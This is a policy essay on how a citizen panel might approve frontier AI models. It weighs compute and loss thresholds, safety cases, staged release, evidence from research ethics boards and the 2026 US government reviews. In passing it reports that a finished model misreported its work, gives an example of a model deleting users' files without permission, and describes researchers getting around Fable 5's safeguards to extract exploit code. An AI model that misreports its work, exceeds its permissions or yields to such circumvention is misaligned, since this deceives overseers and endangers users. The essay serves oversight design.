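Notification brings the model into a class called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", but it is not a request for permission. Developers of models in this class must test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. They may still do most of this work late in the model's life. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers this class, applies its risk process to models the company has deployed externally, and only in some cases to those it uses internally. A citizen panel could make better use of the early notice if its criteria required certain steps, such as a security inspection, before training began.

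Compute is a rough guide to danger, and it is becoming less reliable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A fixed compute threshold therefore lets through more capable models each year.

Training after the main run weakens the compute trigger further. In reinforcement learning, developers can teach a model to work through a problem step by step before answering, which greatly increases what it can do. The EU counts this later training toward its compute threshold, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work into phases. But a computing operation spent on later training may add far more dangerous ability than one spent on pretraining, and a model already above the threshold does not set off the trigger again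 when it improves.

One remedy is to require a new assessment after a given amount of further training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an example in which the developer needs a new assessment once additional training exceeds 10% of the pretraining compute. The example model takes 10²⁶ operations to pretrain, so the developer could add 10²⁵ operations, as many as the EU's threshold for a whole model, without a new assessment. That looks generous if a small amount of reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour.

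Another remedy is to cover companies as well as training runs. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover models by their capabilities and use revenue and spending thresholds to include the largest developers. Spending is harder to disguise than the purpose of a training run, but a panel could not use it to decide which of a company's models to examine.

### What developers can forecast

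In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss is the average penalty it pays for failing to predict the next token in text it has not seen:

loss = −(1 ÷ *N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

*N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity, the word in Pachocki's title, is the same measure on another scale.

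Loss tends to fall fairly smoothly as developers add compute and data, so it is easier to forecast than most things about a model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written for Anthropic, says that loss can help predict how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning entirely.

The connection between loss and particular abilities is much less predictable. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8. Pachocki stresses that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which level. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they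 will be, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

If OpenAI asked a panel to approve a run that would reach 0.69, the members could estimate the model's loss reasonably well but would have almost no idea what they were approving. One member might therefore want to wait for the finished model before deciding, while another might not want it built yet.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a loss they will not go beyond until their ability to understand and monitor models has reached a concrete milestone. This criterion would be set in advance, and a panel could plausibly choose the milestone. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei wants similar limits in law, so that companies could not train or deploy more capable systems without meeting matching safety standards.

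A limit on loss would need careful drafting, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token look lower, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. Suppose one company splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 1,250 tokens with an average loss of 0.64. Both models have a total loss of 800 and predict the passage equally well, but only the second would break a rule that loss per token must stay above 0.70. Measuring loss per character would fix this, though the companies would still have to agree on a common test set.

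A model's loss also cannot fall below a certain floor, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. Mint's *Explained* lists this among the limits that Pachocki acknowledges. As models approach the floor, a small fall in loss should bring a larger gain in ability, so evenly spaced loss limits would become less cautious over time.

### Safety cases during training

Between the forecast and the finished model, pretraining has produced something testable and most of the reinforcement learning is still to come. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous as those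 for aviation or nuclear power.

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's post, the documents must cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. A colleague then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any of them can veto the run. If staff do not respond to an urgent safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

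The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also give every veto to people inside the company, although OpenAI wants auditors to have enough access to check the documents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI has said the international standards it favours would not automatically lead to licensing or mandatory review before release. A government could still give a citizen panel one of the vetoes, but OpenAI has not suggested this.

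A safety case has four parts, according to Buhl and colleagues. For Heron's release they might look like this:

- The scope describes the model, its filter, who may use it and for how long the case holds.
- The objective states what counts as safe enough. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million.
- The argument breaks that objective into smaller claims, such as "the filter stops attempts to get help with a nerve agent" and "the company will notice and close a suspicious account".
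- The evidence supports each claim with test results, outside attempts to break the safeguards and expert opinion.

The reader should assume the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The developer writes the case for safety, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and someone then decides.

Lay members could contribute most on the objective. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe", but engineering alone cannot determine what is acceptable. Members could also look for gaps in the scope. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A nurse or a farmer may think of a misuse that the engineers missed.

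Panel members would find the evidence much harder to judge. They would have to tell realistic attacks on the filter from weak ones, and decide whether any amount of testing could support a figure as small as one in ten million. A dissenting report would help by turning a long technical file into a dispute they can follow. It would help more if the independent verifier wrote it, because an employee of the developer has reasons to soften the criticism.

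The history of safety cases modestly favours judging each system over setting criteria. Industries such as energy and transport used to show that they were safe by following detailed design rules. After serious accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules did not push companies to look for dangers the rule-writers had missed, and regulators began to ask for safety cases instead. However, Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do, and that critics say they can create false confidence.

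### Staged release as a series of smaller decisions

A developer can release a model first to a few partners, then to paying customers and then to everyone. Each step can have its own approval, so nobody has to decide on all the steps at once from test results alone.

The advantage is greatest for rare faults. Suppose a model deletes a user's files without permission once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. A limited release covering a million tasks would almost certainly reveal it, at the cost of about ten incidents, whereas a full release covering a billion tasks would cause about 10,000. (The figures are invented.)

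OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that had been through the company's usual tests but failed in new ways when a limited number of staff used it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. In August 2026, OpenAI reported taking a similar approach to training, using smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards while its largest run was on hold.

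This works less well for deliberate misuse. If Heron goes first to 20 hospitals, none of them will try to make a nerve agent, so a clean record after six months shows very little about what will happen when anyone can open an account. Lorica raises a similar doubt about proposals to make companies release a model publicly for some months before using it in their own research, because public use may not reveal the risks of giving a model access to a laboratory's research tools.

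Approving a model in stages also makes each later stage harder to refuse. By the third approval, customers have rearranged their work around the model, and refusing to go further seems unfair if it has caused no problems. A panel could resist this pressure by fixing the conditions for every stage before the first one, such as a maximum rate of serious faults. The verifier would then move the model up a stage when it met the conditions, and the panel would hear only disputed cases. As with category approval, this system would have to exclude models that the public can download.

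### Deciding early or deciding late

People who want the decision before training argue that it is the only stage when the danger does not yet exist. Once a model exists, someone can steal it, it can cause an accident, and its owner has a large investment to protect. OpenAI's leaders now say developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They add that the rule should apply to the whole industry, because OpenAI was put at a competitive disadvantage when it paused alone.

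Anthropic has also moved toward controls earlier in a model's life. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government power to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would also control the pace of development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that this legislation would require a risk assessment before training. Some politicians think this is still too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

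The case for deciding late is that forecasts miss important facts about a model. Nobody could have learned from the compute or loss of GPT-6.1 Astra's base model that the finished version would misreport its work. A panel that approved or refused that training run would have done so for reasons unrelated to the misreporting. Early refusals also cause losses that go unseen, because nobody finds out what the model would have been good for.

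Developers' safety policies typically schedule tests during training as well as before and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one at the Critical level needs them during development too. A panel could similarly divide its decisions. Before training, it could require conditions that do not depend on forecasting the model's abilities, such as protection against theft, isolation from the internet and a named person with the power to stop training. The panel could decide whether the model's abilities are worth the risk once there is a model to test.

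Better forecasts would strengthen the argument for deciding that question early too, and a government could test how accurate forecasts are. Before each large run, the developer would give the regulator a sealed forecast of the model's expected loss and the probability that it will cross each capability threshold, including after reinforcement learning. The verifier would compare the forecast with its tests of the finished model and record any dangerous ability that nobody had thought to forecast.

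The most important figure would be the share of crossings to which the developer had given a low probability, say below 10%. The regulator would also need to count false alarms, since a developer that always predicts danger would never miss a crossing. If misses and false alarms were both rare, a panel could reasonably rely on a forecast to refuse a run.

Such a record would take years to build because only a few companies train frontier models. If developers missed none of the first 20 crossings, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 5% would take about 60 crossings without a miss. Smaller models would supply more cases, but the forecasts that matter most are for models larger than any that came before.

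## Whether lay members can judge individual cases: evidence from research ethics boards

A panel that decides on finished models needs members who can judge individual models. The Cambridge review board took 100 hours to consider a single technical question, and the HFEA's lay members applied for their posts. Research ethics boards offer many more cases. In the United States, about 2,300 of these boards, called institutional review boards, decide whether researchers may carry out particular studies on people. Their voting members include non-scientists. University officials may stop a study that their board has approved, but they cannot override a refusal.

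Congress required research ethics boards in 1974, two years after the press revealed that government researchers had for decades failed to offer penicillin to African American men with syphilis. Most boards are at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. The boards review federally funded research, and trials of drugs and devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates.

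### Who sits on a board and what it may consider

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), known as the Common Rule, requires boards that review federally funded research to have at least five members. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns, at least one must have mainly non-scientific concerns, and at least one must have no tie to the institution. One person can fill the last two roles, so a board can lawfully have one lay member and four professionals. Even the non-scientist may not be a lay person in the ordinary sense, since a hospital's own lawyer could qualify.

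A full meeting needs a majority of the board's members, including a non-scientist, and a study passes if most of those present approve it. On a five-member board, three people can hold a meeting and two of them can approve a study, even if the non-scientist objects. With all five present, a lone lay member's vote changes the result only if the other four split evenly, so most of a lay member's influence has to come from what they say.

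The members do not write the standards they apply. Under the Common Rule, they must find, among other things, that:

- the researchers have kept the risks to participants as low as they can;
- the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge;
- the researchers choose participants fairly and get their informed consent;
- the study protects participants' privacy where necessary.

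The boards therefore also combine the two approaches. Officials set the criteria in advance, and the members approve cases one by one. Words like "reasonable" in the criteria leave the members a lot of room for judgement.

Under the rule, boards also should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Suppose a university wants to measure how much Heron helps chemistry graduates plan the production of a nerve agent. The board would ask whether the volunteers understood what they had agreed to, whether they would handle anything poisonous, and who would see their results. It would probably not be the board's job to consider the chance that a stranger later uses the findings to kill people, whereas a panel on frontier models would exist largely to consider that kind of risk.

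Many studies never reach a full board meeting. Ordinary classroom research, most anonymous surveys and taste tests of wholesome food are exempt from most of the rule. Other studies qualify for expedited review, in which the chair or an experienced member can approve them alone, if they are on a federal list and involve no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or a routine examination. Minor changes to approved studies can be approved the same way, and researchers need not wait for approval of a change that removes an immediate hazard to participants. The health secretary must review the list at least every eight years. Officials thus approve studies by category, which leaves the boards' meetings free for harder cases.

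A reviewer on the expedited route can approve a study, but only the full board can refuse one. This makes sense when a study poses little risk. For frontier models, a panel might prefer the opposite arrangement, in which one official could refuse a model or refer it to the panel but could not approve it alone.

### What non-scientists do on the boards

*Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* notes that few studies have looked closely at how research ethics boards work, and that even less is known about commercial boards. In research it describes, 28 non-scientists who served on 14 boards at the National Institutes of Health said that they contributed actively to decisions and that the other members listened to them. Other studies, at academic health centres, found that some non-scientists and outside members felt badly prepared and not respected.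 Members of all kinds were unsure what role non-scientists and outside members were meant to play.

All of this evidence is self-reported, and members can feel heard without changing anything. The minutes are not much help either, because they must record how many members voted each way and summarise disputed points, but need not identify who raised an objection. An observer would have to sit in on meetings to find out how often a non-scientist's question led to a safer study.

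Most of the non-scientists at the National Institutes of Health felt that their main responsibility was to check the consent documents. Mistakes in these documents can be serious. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), a GAO testimony to Congress, describes a man who died in 2002 during a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug. The drug's warning label listed some of the serious side effects he suffered, but the board had not made sure that participants were told about them. A careful reader with no medical training could have asked why the label and the information for participants differed. A citizen panel reviewing frontier models would have fewer chances to catch such mistakes, because the people a model could endanger, for example by helping someone make a nerve agent, don't receive consent forms.

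The lay seats also do not always go to lay people. In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) describes joining a hospital's board as a representative of the public after more than 50 years as a research scientist, 25 of them serving on such boards. He was probably very useful, but his service is not evidence about people who have never read a research protocol. According to *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*, the World Health Organization requires a lay person to have no professional training in biomedicine or clinical research. That definition would exclude Butcher. The organisation also wants boards to have enough lay members to influence decisions, and one in five is unlikely to be enough.

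*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*, which covers 38 articles, reports calls for more lay members because they bring great value to reviews, but also difficulty in recruiting and keeping them. A citizen panel that pays its members and covers childcare, as the French convention did, might find recruiting and keeping them easier.

### The same study, different answers

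The best test of whether boards agree comes from Britain, where a single research ethics committee normally approves a study for all participating hospitals. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent the same application to 12 committees. The national body responsible for the committees helped arrange this, and the members did not know that other committees were reviewing the study.

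The committees reviewed a real trial about feeding premature babies during blood transfusions. Some doctors stop feeding because they fear that milk will bring on a dangerous gut disease, while others think that stopping is riskier. The researchers wanted to assign about 4,500 babies at random to one practice or the other, and to enrol every eligible baby unless a parent objected. This opt-out process divided the committees. Nine eventually approved the trial and three refused it, one of which called the process "recruitment without consent". Another committee at first thought the process unethical, but accepted it after the researchers sent more evidence.

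Two of these committees picked at random would disagree 41% of the time (27 of the 66 possible pairs). The true rate could be very different, because 12 committees are a small sample and 61 of the 88 asked declined to take part. The unusual consent process probably caused more disagreement than a routine trial would.

The subject of the committees' disagreement matters more here than its frequency. All three refusals depended on whether a parent's silence counts as consent, which is a question of values rather than medicine. Supporters of citizen panels want lay people to decide this kind of question, and the experiment suggests that thoughtful groups given the same file will sometimes answer it differently. The study does not show whether successive citizen panels would also disagree, or how the lay members of these committees voted.

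Disagreement also helps applicants who can try again. Gale and colleagues advise researchers who still think a refusal is wrong to send a fuller justification to another committee, as the official guidance allows. If each committee had a one in four chance of refusing, independently of the others, two attempts would succeed 94% of the time:

1 − (1/4)² = 15/16

Researchers have reason to try a second committee only if the first refuses their study, so repeated review favors approval. An AI company that could keep reapplying would have the same advantage, so a panel would be wise to require new evidence or a changed model before rehearing a case.

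Written criteria reduce disagreement less than one might hope. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes how a study of the genetics of sepsis went through ethics review in many countries. Italy and Israel both had national guidance, but local institutions interpreted it differently, and only some of the hospitals that wanted to take part could do so. Guidance works better for problems that committees have met before. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* mentions a proposal that committees should only apply written codes consistently, but argues that new research keeps raising ethical problems that committees have to work out for themselves. Frontier models would presumably raise such problems more often than most medical trials do.

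The time boards take varies at least as much as their decisions. Besides the British experiment, three papers give figures on this. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* followed STAR-2, an American study about improving care. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* covers an American genetics network. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* concerns an observational study of patients with brain injuries.

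| Study | Where | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding premature babies | 12 British committees | Median 14 working days after the committee's meeting |
| STAR-2 | 14 American sites | Average 14 days after submission |
| Returning genetic results to patients | Sites in one American network | Median 32 working days, from 11 to 90 |
| Observing brain injuries | 58 European centres with data | Median 114 days after submission, from 1 to 535 |

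The boards cause only part of the delay. STAR-2's sites took an average of 45 days to submit their applications and another 30 to start work after approval, while the boards accounted for about 16% of the total time. The fastest approval in the genetics network came after several years of discussions that included the board's leaders. A short official review may mean that the applicant and the board settled the difficult points earlier, which would worry critics if the applicant were an AI company.

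### A fictitious device and boards that charge for reviews

In 2008 the GAO began testing the system with an invented medical device. The device was supposed to help women heal after surgery, and it matched several of the FDA's published examples of significant-risk devices. Investigators made up a company, a researcher and his medical licence, and wrote a deliberately vague plan for testing the device on people. They sent the plan to three commercial boards, chosen because they required little initial paperwork.

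One board unanimously approved the plan after minor edits and called the study "probably very safe" in its minutes. The investigators had told this board that the FDA had already cleared the device, and nobody there checked, although the FDA has a searchable database. The second board asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and an employee later called the plan "junk". A member of the third board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the members had rejected it unanimously.

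Three boards chosen for their light paperwork cannot show how common such failures are, but they do show that a board of professionals can miss what others see at once. Coast IRB, a Colorado company, approved the study. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* quotes Coast's admission that it had relied on its members' professional credentials to protect the system. Checking a database or asking for a missing test report takes no medical training. Within weeks Coast announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

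The GAO also created a fake review board, with a website and advertisements promising fast approval. The health department registered it without checking any of the details. A real company then asked the fake board to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five more companies made enquiries. Some researchers evidently look for a board that will decide quickly, which gives boards that want their business a reason to rush.

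Commercial boards, which earn their money by reviewing research, have since become much more important. They are called independent because they do not belong to an organisation that conducts or sponsors research. GAO found that their share of the drug research in the FDA's records rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, while mergers, some backed by private equity, reduced the number of boards. The Office of Senator Warren (2023) blamed private equity for worsening both conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. The Common Rule bars members with a conflicting interest from a review, but it does not remove a company's interest in keeping its customers. University boards have a similar problem, because a university usually wants its own research to go ahead.

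None of this proves that commercial boards protect people less well, because nobody knows how well any of the boards protect people. The two federal agencies that oversee them have never measured it, and there is no validated way to do so. The FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and the health department's oversight office aimed for three or four routine ones a year. At that rate, the average board could expect an inspection about once every 17 years. Oversight has probably not improved since, because the health department's office lost staff in 2025, including its director (Report on Research Compliance, *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP*, 2026).

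### One board for a study at many sites

American hospitals in the same trial used to each ask their own board for approval. This was expensive and repetitive, and the boards sometimes contradicted one another, as *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* explains. Having several boards review the same trial could also make each one less careful. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* cites a 2010 editorial by Jerry Menikoff, who argued that responsibility becomes diffuse when many boards review one study, which may expose participants to undue risks.

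Since January 2020, the Common Rule has generally required the American sites in a federally funded study to rely on a single board. The funding agency either names the board or decides whether to accept one that the lead institution proposes.

Single approval ends contradictory rulings within a study, since only one board rules, but it does not make boards agree with each other. Gale and colleagues point out that Britain's system of single approval largely hides the disagreement. Suppose a trial involves 12 hospitals and, as in their experiment, a quarter of boards would refuse it. If each hospital's board decided independently, an average of nine hospitals would take part, and the chance that all 12 would is 3%. With a single board, there is a 75% chance that all 12 take part and a 25% chance that none do. The average is still nine, but whether the trial goes ahead at all depends on which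 board reviews it.

The effect of central review on delay is less clear. In the European brain injury study, approval took a median of 138 days at centres with some form of central review and 50 days at centres with local review. Some of the centres with central review also needed an extensive local review, which slowed them down. But even where one approval covered the whole country and no local review followed, the median was 98 days. These figures are a reason not to assume that one board will be quicker than many, though they don't show that central review caused the delay, because the centres were in different countries with different rules.

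In *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), the FDA proposed a similar requirement for the research it regulates and expected it to let studies start earlier. As of February 2026, the FDA's rule, *Cooperative research* (1981) in the Code of Federal Regulations, still allowed joint review without requiring it.

### Which findings apply to a panel made up of citizens

The boards' long record is weak evidence that a panel made up only of citizens could judge a model like Heron. Specialists usually hold most of the votes on these boards, so even an excellent record would mainly show that experts can decide with a lay member present. On a citizen panel, specialists would advise without voting, as the outside experts whom a review board may invite do now.

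Some of the lay members' complaints might matter less on a citizen panel. Nobody would be the only non-scientist, and members would know their role. Feeling badly prepared would probably be a bigger problem, because a confused member of a review board can leave technical questions to expert colleagues, whom a citizen panel would lack. Its members would need thorough training and staff who work for the panel rather than for the developer.

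Coast's board believed what the applicant told it, a mistake that had little to do with expertise. A citizen panel would depend on developers for even more of its facts, so someone would have to check each important claim before the members heard it. The conflict of interest applies less directly to a citizen panel. If the state paid the panel and companies could not go to another one, its members would have no customers to please, but an independent verifier hired by the developer would be in much the same position as a commercial board.

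Approval times and agreement between boards are poor guides to how well a citizen panel would judge frontier models. A board that has reviewed hundreds of similar drug trials knows what usually goes wrong and can expedite the simple cases. A citizen panel might review a dozen models a year, each with abilities no earlier model had. The boards' difficulties with opt-out consent are probably closer to what the panel would face than their smooth handling of STAR-2.

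Mistakes would also matter more. If a review board underestimates a risk, a patient can still refuse after reading the consent form or leave the trial later, and the harm falls mostly on participants. People who might die in an attack planned with Heron's help have neither choice, and their number has no comparable limit. After approval, boards must normally review riskier studies again at least once a year, and can suspend a study that has caused unexpected serious harm. A panel could usefully have the same powers over a model it had approved, at least if the model stays on the developer's servers.

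A government could learn more about lay competence by copying the GAO's test. It could write an application for an invented model, hide a serious flaw in the evidence, and give the same file and staff support to several groups each of citizens, specialists, and a mix of both. If the citizens found the flaw about as often as the other groups, that would be much stronger evidence for lay approval than the boards' record can provide.

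## Whether case-by-case approval can keep pace with releases

Even if lay members can judge a single model well, a panel that approves each release has to judge models as fast as developers produce them. Between 9 and 18 November 2026, five developers released nine models.

| Developer | Models released |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Gemini 4 Neon |
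| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max |
| Meta | Muse Ember |

Eight of these releases appear in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*, which takes its dates from the developers' announcements. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) covers Meta's release.

It is debatable whether all nine are frontier models. Muse Ember is Meta's smallest, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. But the table leaves out GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI limited to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, so a panel would probably want to review it.

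*एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a tally in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 models released by four American companies between January and 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and seven from Meta. That averages about four a month, but 12 of the 44 came out in the last six weeks of that period, about twice the average rate, and OpenAI alone released four in September.

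### How long the queue would get

The number of cases a panel has open at any time follows from a formula that queueing theorists call Little's law:

cases open = new cases per month × months each case takes

If nine models arrive every month and each review takes a month, the panel has nine cases open at once. At four hearing days per model, it needs 36 hearing days a month, but a month has only about 21 working days.

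The formula holds only while the panel closes cases as fast as they arrive. A panel that sat every working day could finish about five cases a month, so if nine arrived, the backlog would grow by four a month. After six months, 24 models would be waiting, and a company that applied then would wait nearly five months for a hearing. Several panels could sit in parallel, but they might contradict each other. If each heard one case a month, the government would need nine panels.

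Professional testers have not shown that they can keep pace with releases either. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. That is perhaps two a month, counting from 2024, when its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic began. CAISI also does not have to decide whether a company may release the models it tests.

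### Reviewing only large gains

A panel would have far fewer models to review if only large gains in capability qualified. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one index of model capability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model has led for as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and a model typically leads for about seven weeks. At that rate, a panel that reviewed only new leaders would review seven or eight models a year.

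| What the panel reviews | New cases a month | Hearing days a month | Cases open if reviews take 30 days | Cases open if reviews take 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every release, at November's pace | 9 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| Every release, at the four companies' average for 2026 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Only models that take the lead on Epoch's index | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Ordinary citizens have already managed the workload in the last row. The French climate convention met for 21 days in about nine months, or 2.3 days a month.

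A model's overall ranking is a poor guide to its danger. A specialised model such as GPT-6 Cyber might be dangerous without ever topping a general index, and Heron might rank third overall yet be the first model able to help someone make a nerve agent. A panel would do better to ask whether a model goes well beyond earlier ones in any of several dangerous abilities. This test would bring in more cases than the last row shows.

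Companies could also stay under a limit on gains by releasing more often. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says some people found GPT-5 disappointing because more frequent releases had made each improvement look smaller. Suppose a developer must apply for approval if a model scores ten points above its predecessor. Five releases that each gain four points would add 20 points without requiring an application. The drafters could prevent this by measuring the gain from the last model the panel reviewed.

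An independent verifier would have to do the measuring. Anthropic has promised the US government expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, but it has not defined "materially". If a panel's workload depended on such a term, the verifier should decide which models meet it, because a developer in a hurry has a reason to call its new model a minor update.

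### The June 2026 executive order

The US government came closest to approving frontier models case by case in the summer of 2026. Officials made the decisions, so the episode is useful evidence about speed and criteria but not about lay judgement.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This alarmed some federal officials. The administration drafted an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days to examine advanced models. Trump called off the signing in May because he feared the order would weaken American companies' lead over China (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*). Some industry officials wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*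 (2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. These partners may get the model well before the public does, so the public could wait longer than 30 days, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

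The order does not authorise mandatory licensing, but a law firm writing on Mondaq (2026) suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and extra national security scrutiny.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone.

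Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company was defending its own product, but it says researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. It also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow weakness like this, no developer could release anything.

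The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress". On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after it went offline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look actively for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

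In a post reproduced in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president's order had disclaimed any power to license models, but export controls gave the government another way to reach much the same result.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

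OpenAI got milder treatment. By 26 June it had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI then released the model to only about 20 government-approved companies, at the government's request. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) says that the administration would approve customers case by case and that its criteria were unclear.

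OpenAI complied but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that a process like this should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people who defend computer systems. OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process for future model releases". The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

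In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that critics complained the government was improvising a licensing system. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called it an "informal" regime with "no consistent rules". With no published criteria and no way to appeal, officials could favour one company over another, and this would be hard to prove.

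### A framework that nobody outside can read

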